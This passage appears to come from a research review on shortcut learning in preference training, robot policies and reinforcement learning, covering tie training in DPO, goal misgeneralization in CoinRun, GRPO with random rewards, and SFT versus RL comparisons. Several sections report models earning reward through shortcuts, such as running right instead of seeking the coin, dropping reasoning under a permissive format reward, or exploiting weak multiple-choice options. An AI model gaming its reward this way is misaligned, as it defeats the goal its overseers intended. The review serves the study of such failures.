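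If people judged only quality, with the random noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and the model's features captured quality completely, the two terms would cancel even if better answers were usually longer. The length cue keeps its weight when it helps to predict people's choices beyond what the quality features predict. This happens if people like length for its own sake or if those features measure quality imperfectly, and both seem likely in practice.

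More data of the same kind does not help, because the averages in the formula depend on how people collected the pairs, not how many they collected. Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall under changed conditions into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and an error due to the change in the cue, which doesn't. When they trained a small neural network on generated pairs, its accuracy on a test that reversed the cue stayed at about 25 percent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

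The approximation holds only for margins well below 1, although the target margin in the fit is 2. The approximation therefore describes early training, or data in which the features predict preferences only weakly. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with neural networks and language models fall outside this range, so those experiments test whether the pattern still holds where the proof does not apply.

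### Training on ties

To counter the shortcut, Moya and colleagues add *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue. They label one answer as the winner at random and leave the DPO loss function unchanged. Averaged over both labels, the loss on a tie is approximately $z^2/8$ plus a constant, where $z$ is the margin, so it is lowest when the margin is zero. Since the two answers have the same quality features, the margin can come only from the cues. Training on ties therefore shrinks the weights on the cues without directly affecting the weight on quality.

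The exact loss works the same way. At a margin of 2, the model has a loss of 0.13 if the random label agrees with it and 2.13 if it doesn't. The average is 1.13, compared with 0.69 for a model that has no preference. The labels have to be balanced, because if the longer answer were always labeled the winner, the model would learn from the ties to prefer length.

Moya and colleagues calculate how far the weights shrink in a simplified case. If a quarter of the pairs are ties, and the squared difference in the cue is on average five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, the weight on the cue falls to at most 38 percent of its former value.

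One experiment used a language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also gave details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, that correlated with the better hotel in training but did not affect which hotel was better.

| Training data | Same correlation in the test | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
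|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ordinary pairs and informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The "informative" ties were pairs of nearly equal hotels with very different superficial details. Ties with less contrast in those details raised the last score only to 77 percent, so the benefit did not come only from extra training examples. Oddly, the tie-trained model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. If the ties had simply shrunk the weight on the cues, the score with the correlation removed should lie between the other two.

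Some ties help more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues showed that a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two answers, and changes the weights more when the margin is further from zero. They trained a model on ordinary pairs, measured its margin on every available tie, and kept the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative. With 500 ties chosen this way, a language model scored 92.1 percent on hotels with the correlation reversed, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ties. On another task, where the model had to prefer the safer of two answers and ignore how many emojis each contained, it scored 68.4 percent with selected ties and 59.3 percent with random ones.

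In these experiments the researchers made the ties themselves, by swapping a hotel's superficial details or deleting emojis, so they could be fairly sure that the answers were equally good. Selection by margin could be less reliable with ties from human raters, because a large margin may mean either that the model relies on a cue or that one answer is better and the rater missed it.

A discussion of the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a limit of tie training. If raters can judge only how good an answer looks after careful inspection, the answers they mark as tied will look equally good to them but may differ in real quality. Tie training can then reduce a model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but it can't correct errors that raters miss even after careful inspection.

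### Variety and overlap in robot data

Large robot datasets usually combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own camera position, furniture and tasks. The background and camera position can therefore indicate which laboratory made a recording and which tasks are likely. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied this in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings. When asked to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, three robot models trained on the collection all tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

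Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as viewpoint, goes with the task when a dataset has two equally large parts that share no tasks and no viewpoints. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association is

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of tasks and of viewpoints within each part, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per part, $C$ is 0 and the association is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints per part, $C$ is 8 and the association is one third.

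More variety makes the cue less useful, but removing it completely requires the parts of the dataset to overlap. The scale divides the shared information by the total variety, and without overlap the shared information stays at one bit, because any viewpoint still identifies its part of the dataset. With four tasks per part, a robot that goes only by viewpoint picks the right task a quarter of the time.

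In simulation, Xing and colleagues tied camera viewpoints to object positions in the training data, then tested models on the combinations missing from training. More variety within each part of the training data and smaller differences between the parts generally reduced reliance on the viewpoint. But when they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, one model's success rate dropped to zero, because the extra variety had made the viewpoint a better predictor of the task.

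They also fine-tuned a pretrained model on a real robot arm with two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When the viewpoints were switched, the robot succeeded in 20 percent of trials. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75 percent, although the training data still showed each of the first two objects from only one viewpoint. Generating the missing views with an image model, without new recordings, raised success from 20 to 55 percent.

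The robot study *Same Scene, Different Task* used its counterfactual pairs for training. In the recordings, a robot put each cube on a plate of the same colour. The changed instructions specified new combinations, such as a yellow cube and a green plate. There were no recordings of the correct movements for these combinations, so the study took them from recordings of the same step in other tasks. On a real robot, successes on new colour combinations rose from 9 to 43 out of 60 trials.

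This method also includes a contrastive loss, which trains the model to represent the same step similarly across recordings. In simulation, two models trained without the contrastive loss or the counterfactual pairs succeeded on 2 and 4 percent of new combinations. The contrastive loss alone did not remove the shortcut, with success rates of 0.3 and 6 percent. Adding the counterfactual pairs raised these to 84 and 72 percent. The comparison did not include the pairs without the contrastive loss, so the loss may still have contributed to the final result.

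### Knowledge, cost and overcorrection

The methods differ most in what the designer has to know beforehand.

| Method | What the designer must know | Main cost | How it can overcorrect or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting wrong answers | The relations that wrong answers could follow | Little for generated puzzles; expert work elsewhere | Weaker performance on ordinary wrong answers |
| Balanced pairs | Which part of the input models ignore | People to find and label a second picture for each question | Loss of regularities that are true and useful |
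| Counterfactual edits | The right answer after each edit, but not the cue | 4 to 5 minutes of work per edit | Neglect of unedited parts of the rule; new cues from editors' habits |
| Adversarial filtering | Nothing about the cue | Lost data | Removal of examples in which the rule is easy to see |
| Ties | Which answers are equally good | Judging or constructing equal answers | Less weight on quality if the answers are not really equal |
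| Overlapping robot data | Which factors should vary independently | New recordings or generated images | New shortcuts if each task gets its own conditions |

Ties and counterfactual edits can weaken cues that nobody has identified. A counterfactual edit leaves most of a text unchanged, so it balances all the cues in the unchanged part. A set of ties weakens any cue that differs between the tied answers. But researchers have tested tie training mainly on cues they planted themselves, and finding suitable ties automatically in real preference data is still an open problem.

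Human edits to a small dataset cost a modest amount. Kaushik and colleagues spent $10,778, paying 65 cents for each revision and 15 cents for each check. Studies disagree on whether the money would be better spent on ordinary examples. Joshi and He cite one study that found edited examples worthwhile for question answering only if they were much cheaper than new ones, and another that found the cost per example to be about the same. Joshi and He themselves found that the advantage of edited data levelled off as the dataset grew, probably because new edits mostly repeated earlier kinds of edit.

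Balancing can remove knowledge that a model should have. Most bananas are yellow, and a person who sees one in poor light is right to assume it is yellow. If a dataset paired every question about a banana's colour with one yellow and one green picture, it would train a model not to make that assumption. Goyal and colleagues' workers often couldn't find the second picture in such cases, so their dataset partly kept this regularity.

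Discarding examples has a more direct drawback, since it leaves less data to train on. *When More is Less* (2023) studied medical data from several hospitals, where a model can use signs of which hospital a record came from to predict disease. Removing records until disease was equally common at each hospital often helped, but not always. Balancing helped more consistently when the datasets being compared were the same size, so some of the failures came from having less data. Even at equal size, the balanced data were not always the best choice.

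*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* asks whether any amount of balancing can remove every superficial cue from a natural-language dataset and still leave enough to learn, and whether an algorithm could find that amount. The paper leaves both questions open. In Hill and colleagues' puzzles, a designer can come close to this balance because a program generates every picture and there are only four relations.

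## Experiments on what policy-gradient training learns from reward

Experiments on what policy-gradient training learns from reward usually keep the training method fixed and change the reward, the data or the starting model. If only one of these changes, researchers can attribute any difference in the learned skill to it. These experiments can't show whether policy gradients lead to more or fewer shortcuts than other objectives, because that would require matched models trained with cross-entropy or a contrastive loss.

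### Running right instead of seeking the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach.

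Here the rule is to reach the coin, and the shortcut is to run right. The reward matched the rule, since the agent earned it only by touching the coin, but running right also led to the coin in every training level.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made agents much more likely to pursue a moved coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. These levels are conflict examples, because an agent that only runs right can reach the end without getting any reward.

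The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of its goal, because an agent that ignores coins often runs into them. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The study suggests that the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental contact by measuring how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Accidental contact may also help explain why so few random levels were enough. An agent that runs right earns a reward on some random levels and nothing on others, so training has some successful behavior to reinforce.

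*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the coin experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent. The shortcut was harder to remove in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents kept going to the corner after the cheese had moved. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

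Agents that miss the coin could be running right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right. PPO's second network, which predicts future reward, trained on the same levels and rewards but learned a different cue. Its predictions were highest near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no measurable difference to them.

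### Colour, shape and what an agent learned first

In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents learned to reach a yellow line, whose colour and shape were equally reliable cues. When the agents could then choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so they had relied mainly on colour.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

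The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. The *salience* of a cue, meaning how readily training picks it up, therefore probably depends on the objects and the network.

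An agent's earlier training mattered too. To predict its effect, Brown and Young built a *latent policy gradient* model, which summarises an agent's preferences in ten numbers $w$ instead of the 4.8 million in its network. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v=\phi\cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ holds the saliences and is the same for every agent. The model then simulates policy-gradient training on $w$ alone. If a stage of training runs until it converges, with only the goal object in the maze, it changes $w$ to

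$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot Sw}{\|S^{\top}\phi\|^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

A fully trained agent assigns its goal a value of $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant. Each stage therefore raises the goal's value to $1/\tau$, with more salient features receiving more of the increase.

Suppose $1/\tau$ is 5, shapes have a salience of 2 and colours a salience of 1, and features do not affect one another. Training on a red cross gives the cross shape a value of 4 and red a value of 1. If the next goal is a black cross, its shape already supplies 4 of the required 5, so the second stage adds only 1. The shape's value rises to 4.8 and black gets 0.2, while red stays at 1. An agent trained only on the black cross would give black a value of 1.

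Brown and Young saw all these effects in their trained agents. Features from the first stage kept their value, and a feature shared by both stages grew stronger and held back learning of the new feature that accompanied it. The last effect resembles gradient starvation, except that the dominant cue comes from an earlier task.

Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, but it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. The evidence comes from one type of network in one type of maze, with one training run per agent.

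### Geometry questions without the diagrams

A reward for correct answers does not guarantee that a model learns from all of its input. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that take both images and text. The researchers used GRPO to train a model with 3 billion parameters on geometry questions. Some runs used the real diagrams, while others replaced them with a text description or a plain gray image, or left them out. Before this training, the model's accuracy with real diagrams was 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much accuracy each kind of training added on tests with and without diagrams.

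| Training input besides the question | Gain, tested with diagrams | Gain, tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 0.238 | 0.036 |
| Text description | 0.171 | 0.037 |
| No image | 0.137 | 0.044 |
| Gray image | 0.125 | 0.032 |

The model gained 0.137 when trained with no image, more than half of the 0.238 it gained when trained with real diagrams. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray images produced nearly four fifths of the gain from real ones.

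Training without images gave about half of the full gain even on questions where the marking program could already read the untrained model's answer, so the models hadn't only learned to format their answers. They also still needed the diagrams, as the last column shows. Training without images seems to have made the models better at using the visual information they could already extract. This is a real improvement and not necessarily a shortcut, but it means that a higher score on geometry questions is poor evidence of better vision.

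Ye and colleagues therefore tested separate visual skills. Training the smaller model on geometry questions raised its accuracy at reading the value of a marked point by 0.143 with real diagrams and by 0.138 with gray images. It hardly changed the model's ability to find a point by name and read its coordinate. In two longer runs with real diagrams, accuracy on geometry questions rose to 0.436 and 0.453, while accuracy at finding named points fell from 0.455 to 0.407 and 0.413. The longer runs also trained the image encoder, which the shorter runs had left unchanged, so the longer training may not be the only cause.

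### A point that moves while the question stays the same

Ye and colleagues then built training questions that require a model to find something in a picture. One picture shows eight labelled points on a grid, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In a second version, K8 has moved to (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, so the answer to the same question is now 6.

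The two versions form a counterfactual pair, so a model that ignores the picture can't get both right. In other pairs, a different point becomes the lowest, or the picture changes in a way that should not affect the answer.

The question doesn't name K8, so the model has to identify the right point before reading its coordinate. Ye and colleagues call this skill *discovery*. Half of the 2,880 training prompts were coordinate questions of this kind, and the other half were questions about the point's label.

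The questions also had to be learnable, so before training, Ye and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the larger model with the picture and 16 without it. Without the picture, only 0.3 percent of the answers were right. For 93 percent of the prompts, the model was right more often with the picture than without it, and its answers with the picture included both right and wrong ones. Groups of answers to these prompts were therefore likely to be mixed, which would give GRPO a correctness signal.

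They then trained the model with ordinary GRPO. Half of the reward depended on the answer being correct and half on its format. The training pictures had 8 or 12 points, and the main test used new pictures with 20.

| How the question identifies the point | Before training | After 30 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a relation, such as "lowest" | 0.425 | 0.740 | 0.875 |
| By name | 0.620 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
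| By name and an arrow | 0.610 | 0.820 | 0.890 |

Accuracy at discovery rose from 0.425 to 0.875. The model also improved on questions that named or marked the point, although it had not trained on either type. On a separate set of named-point questions, made before the training data, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 0.768 to 0.948. But scores on marked plots and tables in other visual styles changed by at most 0.053. The model had learned to find and read points in coordinate plots, and nobody has shown that this skill carries over to photographs.

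When Ye and colleagues replaced the test pictures with gray images, the trained model's accuracy at discovery fell to zero, so the model was using the pictures. They also trained models on gray images for 30 steps and tested them with real pictures. In four runs, these models gained essentially nothing at discovery, whereas training on gray images gave about half of the full gain on the geometry questions. The discovery result was almost inevitable, because a model can hardly ever earn the reward for a correct answer to those questions without seeing the picture.

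Another control is more informative because the model could still earn the reward. Ye and colleagues kept the real training pictures but added a caption from which the model could read the answer. By step 30, the model got 97 to 99 percent of its training answers right, but its accuracy at discovery on new pictures without captions had risen by only 0.120, compared with 0.323 for models trained without captions. Adding the caption removed nearly two thirds of the gain, with the same pictures, reward and number of training steps.

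Training on a mixture of one third constructed and two thirds ordinary questions also raised discovery, by 0.275 in 30 steps, compared with a rise of 0.330 for constructed questions alone and a slight fall for ordinary questions alone. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about its starting level of 0.51 with the mixture but fell to 0.42 with constructed questions alone, mainly because the model did worse on multiple-choice questions. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

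Multiple-choice questions also carry the risk that a model will earn the reward by eliminating implausible options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) argues that weak wrong options let a model earn the reward with flawed reasoning, and that this happens less often when the wrong options match likely misconceptions. Hill and colleagues' contrasting answers served the same purpose for models trained with cross-entropy on picture puzzles.

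### What GRPO can amplify

Ye and colleagues' larger model could already find the right point in more than four out of ten cases, so GRPO had successes to reinforce. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO on models that start with little or no ability.

They analysed an idealised version of GRPO that maximises a right-or-wrong reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. This is the problem behind DPO, and its best solution has the same form. If the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability $Q$, the optimised model does so with probability

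$$P=\frac{aQ}{1-Q+aQ}, \qquad a=e^{1/\beta}$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.2, $a$ is about 148. A success rate of 10 percent becomes 94 percent, a rate of 0.1 percent becomes 13 percent, and a rate of one in a million becomes about 0.015 percent. A rate of zero stays at zero, so in this sense GRPO only reweights answers the base model can already give.

The theorem treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Success on easy prompts could therefore make correct answers to harder ones more likely. The proof does not cover this transfer, so Ni and colleagues tested for it.

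The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, from scratch to know exactly what the models had seen. The models learned to transform short strings of symbols. A *traversal* replaces each symbol according to a fixed table, so TSKE3 becomes 4EUOT, and a *shift* moves the first symbol to the end, so TSKE3 becomes SKE3T. The models went through long pretraining, short supervised fine-tuning on familiar tasks, and then GRPO on 1,000 examples of either familiar or new tasks.

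| What changed | Familiar tasks | New task | Accuracy after GRPO, new task absent from pretraining | Gain when pretraining included the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | One or two traversals | Three traversals | 0% | 8 to 39 points |
| Length | 5 or 6 symbols | 7 symbols | 0% | Up to 21 points |
| Token representation | One set of symbols | A second set with an equivalent table | 0% | Up to 30 points |
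| Composition | Two traversals or two shifts | One of each | 0% | Up to 6 or 10 points, depending on the order |

When only 2.5 percent of the pretraining examples combined the two operations, the model got 75 percent of such tasks right before GRPO, so GRPO had less room to improve it.

One result fits the pattern less well. A model pretrained only on two- and three-traversal tasks got no single-traversal tasks right at first, but GRPO on single traversals raised its accuracy by about 6 points. Ni and colleagues attribute the gain to what the model had already learned from the longer tasks, which include a single traversal as one step.

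The token test is the closest to a change of input format. GRPO on the original symbols made the model worse on the second set. If a string contained just one symbol from the second set, the model did as badly after GRPO as before.

These failures are weak evidence that the models had learned a shortcut. A model that has never seen the second set of symbols has no way to match them to the originals. With even 20 symbols to choose from, a random guess at a string of five would be right once in 3.2 million attempts, so GRPO would almost never have a success to reward. A large language model has usually seen several ways of writing the same thing, so its starting point is more like that of the models in the last column.

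Differences in pretraining may also explain why GRPO's benefits vary so much between real language models. In Ni and colleagues' tests, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 31.2 points on a mathematics benchmark and 5.2 points on questions about drugs. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 1.4 points in mathematics and 16.7 points on the drug questions.

### Gains from random rewards

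If GRPO mainly strengthens what a model can already do, it may sometimes need very little information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the model was rewarded for correct answers. Accuracy rose by 13.8 points when it was rewarded only for the answer's format, and by 24.1 points when it was rewarded for matching an incorrect answer.

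In theory, random rewards should have no effect on average. Every answer is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage, so the expected policy gradient is zero.

The published version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch can move the model. With a limit of 20 percent, clipping keeps a token with a probability of 5 percent from rising much above 6 percent. A token with a probability of 90 percent can never reach the upper limit, since that would require a probability of 108 percent. Clipping therefore restricts increases more for rare tokens than for common ones, so common behaviour becomes more common even when the reward is random. In Qwen2.5-Math, the common behaviour included reasoning in code, which tends to give more accurate answers. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards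 actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code reasoning rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent under random rewards.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues object that the gain is an artefact of the algorithm. They compared GRPO and PPO with RLOO and REBEL, two methods that follow the true policy gradient more closely. RLOO and REBEL left the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math roughly unchanged under random rewards and improved it only under correct ones. GRPO and PPO changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. On a much simpler problem, a choice between two options with the same average reward, GRPO drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

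Other objections concern the base model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included many of the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that this kind of training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers on reinforcement learning may exaggerate their gains by measuring the base model's accuracy badly.

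Clipping and memorisation probably do not explain all the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proved limits on the effect of clipping and concluded that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. It also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that accurate models benefit more because they give fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task. The model almost never reasoned in code on those tasks, so greater use of code cannot explain the gains in general.

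Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems to avoid leaked test questions. They compared two saved versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after training had begun on more task-focused text. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. On answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. Both versions saw the same mix of right and wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the difference between them.

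The prompt also affected how much accuracy improved. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens, leaving nothing to solve. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 percent.

The best runs are a poor guide to how much random rewards improve accuracy. In the experiment with stored answers, one run raised the later version's accuracy from 13.5 to 80 percent, but the average gain in its group was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best run by its test accuracy also reintroduces the information about right answers that random rewards exclude. The averages are better evidence, and they show that training can improve accuracy without correctness feedback, though by much less than in the best runs.

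Random rewards are therefore a useful control in research on shortcuts. If a model improves almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones, the improvement is poor evidence that it learned the rule from the reward. Ye and colleagues used gray images as a similar control in their geometry experiment, to measure how much of the gain did not depend on visual information during training.

### The easiest rewarded format

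The reward can also affect whether a model reasons before it answers. Researchers often reward a fixed format in which the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, compared this with a reward that accepted several formats, including an answer with no reasoning. With the more permissive reward, the model ended up giving only the answer in every run, across five model families and three policy-gradient methods.

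Accuracy was lower with the permissive reward in 21 of 24 comparisons and less than one percentage point higher in the other three. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 92.4 percent with the fixed-format reward and 85.5 percent with the permissive one. Unlike an ordinary shortcut, skipping the reasoning hurt accuracy even on familiar kinds of problem. It still earned reward in training because an answer without reasoning satisfied the format part of the reward.

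In a further experiment, Sanyal and colleagues rewarded three formats equally but let each answer count towards only one. Training settled on the easiest format every time, and the rewards for the other two never rose. They also tested nested formats, in which an answer in the hardest format also satisfied the easier ones. The models learned the easiest format first, even when the hardest carried four times the reward. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models ever learned the hardest format when the rewards were equal. According to the introduction they never did, but in the results the reward for that format rises later in training.

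Sanyal and colleagues interpret these results as a bias towards simplicity in policy-gradient training. The models' initial tendencies may be part of the explanation, because training strengthens frequent successes first, as in the three-strategy example, and does not reinforce a format that never appears among the sampled answers. But they are unlikely to explain everything, because dropping the reasoning required a large change from the starting model. With a penalty of 0.1 for moving away from that model, the model learned the answer-only format, and with a penalty of 0.3 it did not. Repeating the experiment on mutually exclusive formats with models that already favoured the hardest one would help to separate the two explanations.

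## Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on changed rules and formats

In "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", Chu and colleagues trained copies of one model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with reinforcement learning (RL), then tested them with changed card values, command names or pictures. RL improved performance on every changed test, while SFT made it worse. Later studies also found that ordinary SFT often does badly on such tests, but several closed the gap with RL by changing only the SFT training data, which suggests that the loss function may not be the cause.

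### Revalued cards and renamed directions

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that takes text and images as input. They first trained it on each task with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of compute for each. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

The other task was navigation through real city streets. The model followed written directions, looked for landmarks and chose one action at a time. In training it gave each turn as a compass direction, such as "northeast", but the test required relative directions, such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. Two further tests kept the same conventions and changed only the pictures, from black card suits to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

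| Test | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards in images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, renamed directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation in images, renamed directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards in images, red suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation in images, other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

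The navigation scores for renamed directions measure accuracy on individual steps, not whole routes. Routes average about ten steps, so if errors were independent, the gain from 80.8 to 91.8 percent would raise the share of completed routes from about 12 to over 40 percent. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1 percent of routes with renamed directions. The test in other cities has only 18 routes, so its three scores correspond to 3, 14 and 2 completed routes.

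The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent is the most striking result. The starting model could already use the relative directions, so further SFT destroyed that ability. The commands for going forward and stopping were the same in both versions, so a model that only kept using compass names for its turns should still have got some steps right. A score this close to zero suggests that the damage went beyond the names for turns.

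The card results are harder to interpret. RL gained only 3.5 points in the text version and still failed on 85 percent of hands. The new convention also introduces card values above 10, which never occurred in training, so a model could assign the king its new value correctly and then fail at the arithmetic.

During RL, the model also received feedback. After a wrong answer, a checking program sent it a message about the failure and let it try again, up to five times in the card game. A hand counted as solved if any attempt worked. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts, RL gained 6.0 points on the new card values with ten attempts, 3.0 with five and only 0.5 with one. Most of the benefit depended on the chance to correct mistakes. SFT normally used only correct first answers, but it also made the model worse on the new values when the examples included errors and checker messages,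 so the lack of such examples does not explain its decline.

RL also needed SFT. Every run failed when RL started from the original model, which tended to give long, unstructured replies. When RL started from a model that had gone through too much SFT and got under 1 percent of renamed directions right, it could not restore the lost ability. Both models produced too few successes for RL to reinforce.

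In the image version of the card game, RL made the model better at recognising the cards, and SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT makes the model focus on the many reasoning tokens and neglect the few that name the cards. However, their reward penalised misreading a card, so RL trained card recognition directly. SFT also did poorly on familiar card images, where none of its runs kept improving beyond 30 percent, so a failure to transfer can at most partly explain its low scores on new ones.

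### Varying the prompts

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether SFT fails because models learn to ignore a convention that is the same in every training prompt. They used the text version of the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban commands were "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts replaced these with letters, digits or arbitrary symbols and stated what each one meant.

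A low score on such a test doesn't show why the model failed. Lin and colleagues therefore built "fake" environments, in which the prompt states the new convention but the scoring program still applies the old one. A model that ignores the stated convention should do as well there as on the familiar task. After SFT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 92 percent of Sokoban puzzles with familiar commands, none with letters as commands, and 90 percent in the fake version, which is consistent with the model ignoring the stated convention.

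Lin and colleagues then varied the prompts. Each Sokoban example used four random words as commands and explained what each one meant, and the card examples used several sets of values for the face cards. The table shows the results for Llama in the card game. "Answers" means SFT on final answers alone, and "reasoning" means SFT on answers with the steps written out.

| Training | Familiar values | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Fake: old values still count |
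|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| SFT, answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 0% |
| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 0% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 0% |

Varied prompts removed the shortcut, since the score in the fake version fell from 68 percent to zero. In Sokoban, varied prompts raised accuracy from 0 to 89 percent when the commands were letters. This would be expected if the cue no longer helped the model.

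But on Chu and colleagues' own test, where the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts alone raised accuracy only from 0 to 6 percent. The model did much better when the face cards were worth 5, a number it knew from other cards, so most of the remaining difficulty was probably arithmetic. Written reasoning solved most of that problem. In the card game it worked almost as well without varied prompts, perhaps because the reasoning includes a step that looks up each card's value. In Sokoban the model needed both reasoning and varied prompts. When the commands were letters, Llama solved 32 percent of puzzles with reasoning alone and 95 percent with both. The combination also raised its score on larger boards with two boxes from 8 to 30 percent.

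The contradictory line in Chu and colleagues' sample prompt can't fully explain the failures, because SFT on answers alone still failed with Lin and colleagues' template, which has no such contradiction.

The shortcut explains Llama's failures better than it explains those of the second model, Qwen2.5-7B. After SFT on answers, Qwen solved 23 percent of hands with face cards worth 5 and only 1 percent in the fake card game, so it was not simply applying the old values. In Sokoban, Qwen behaved like Llama.

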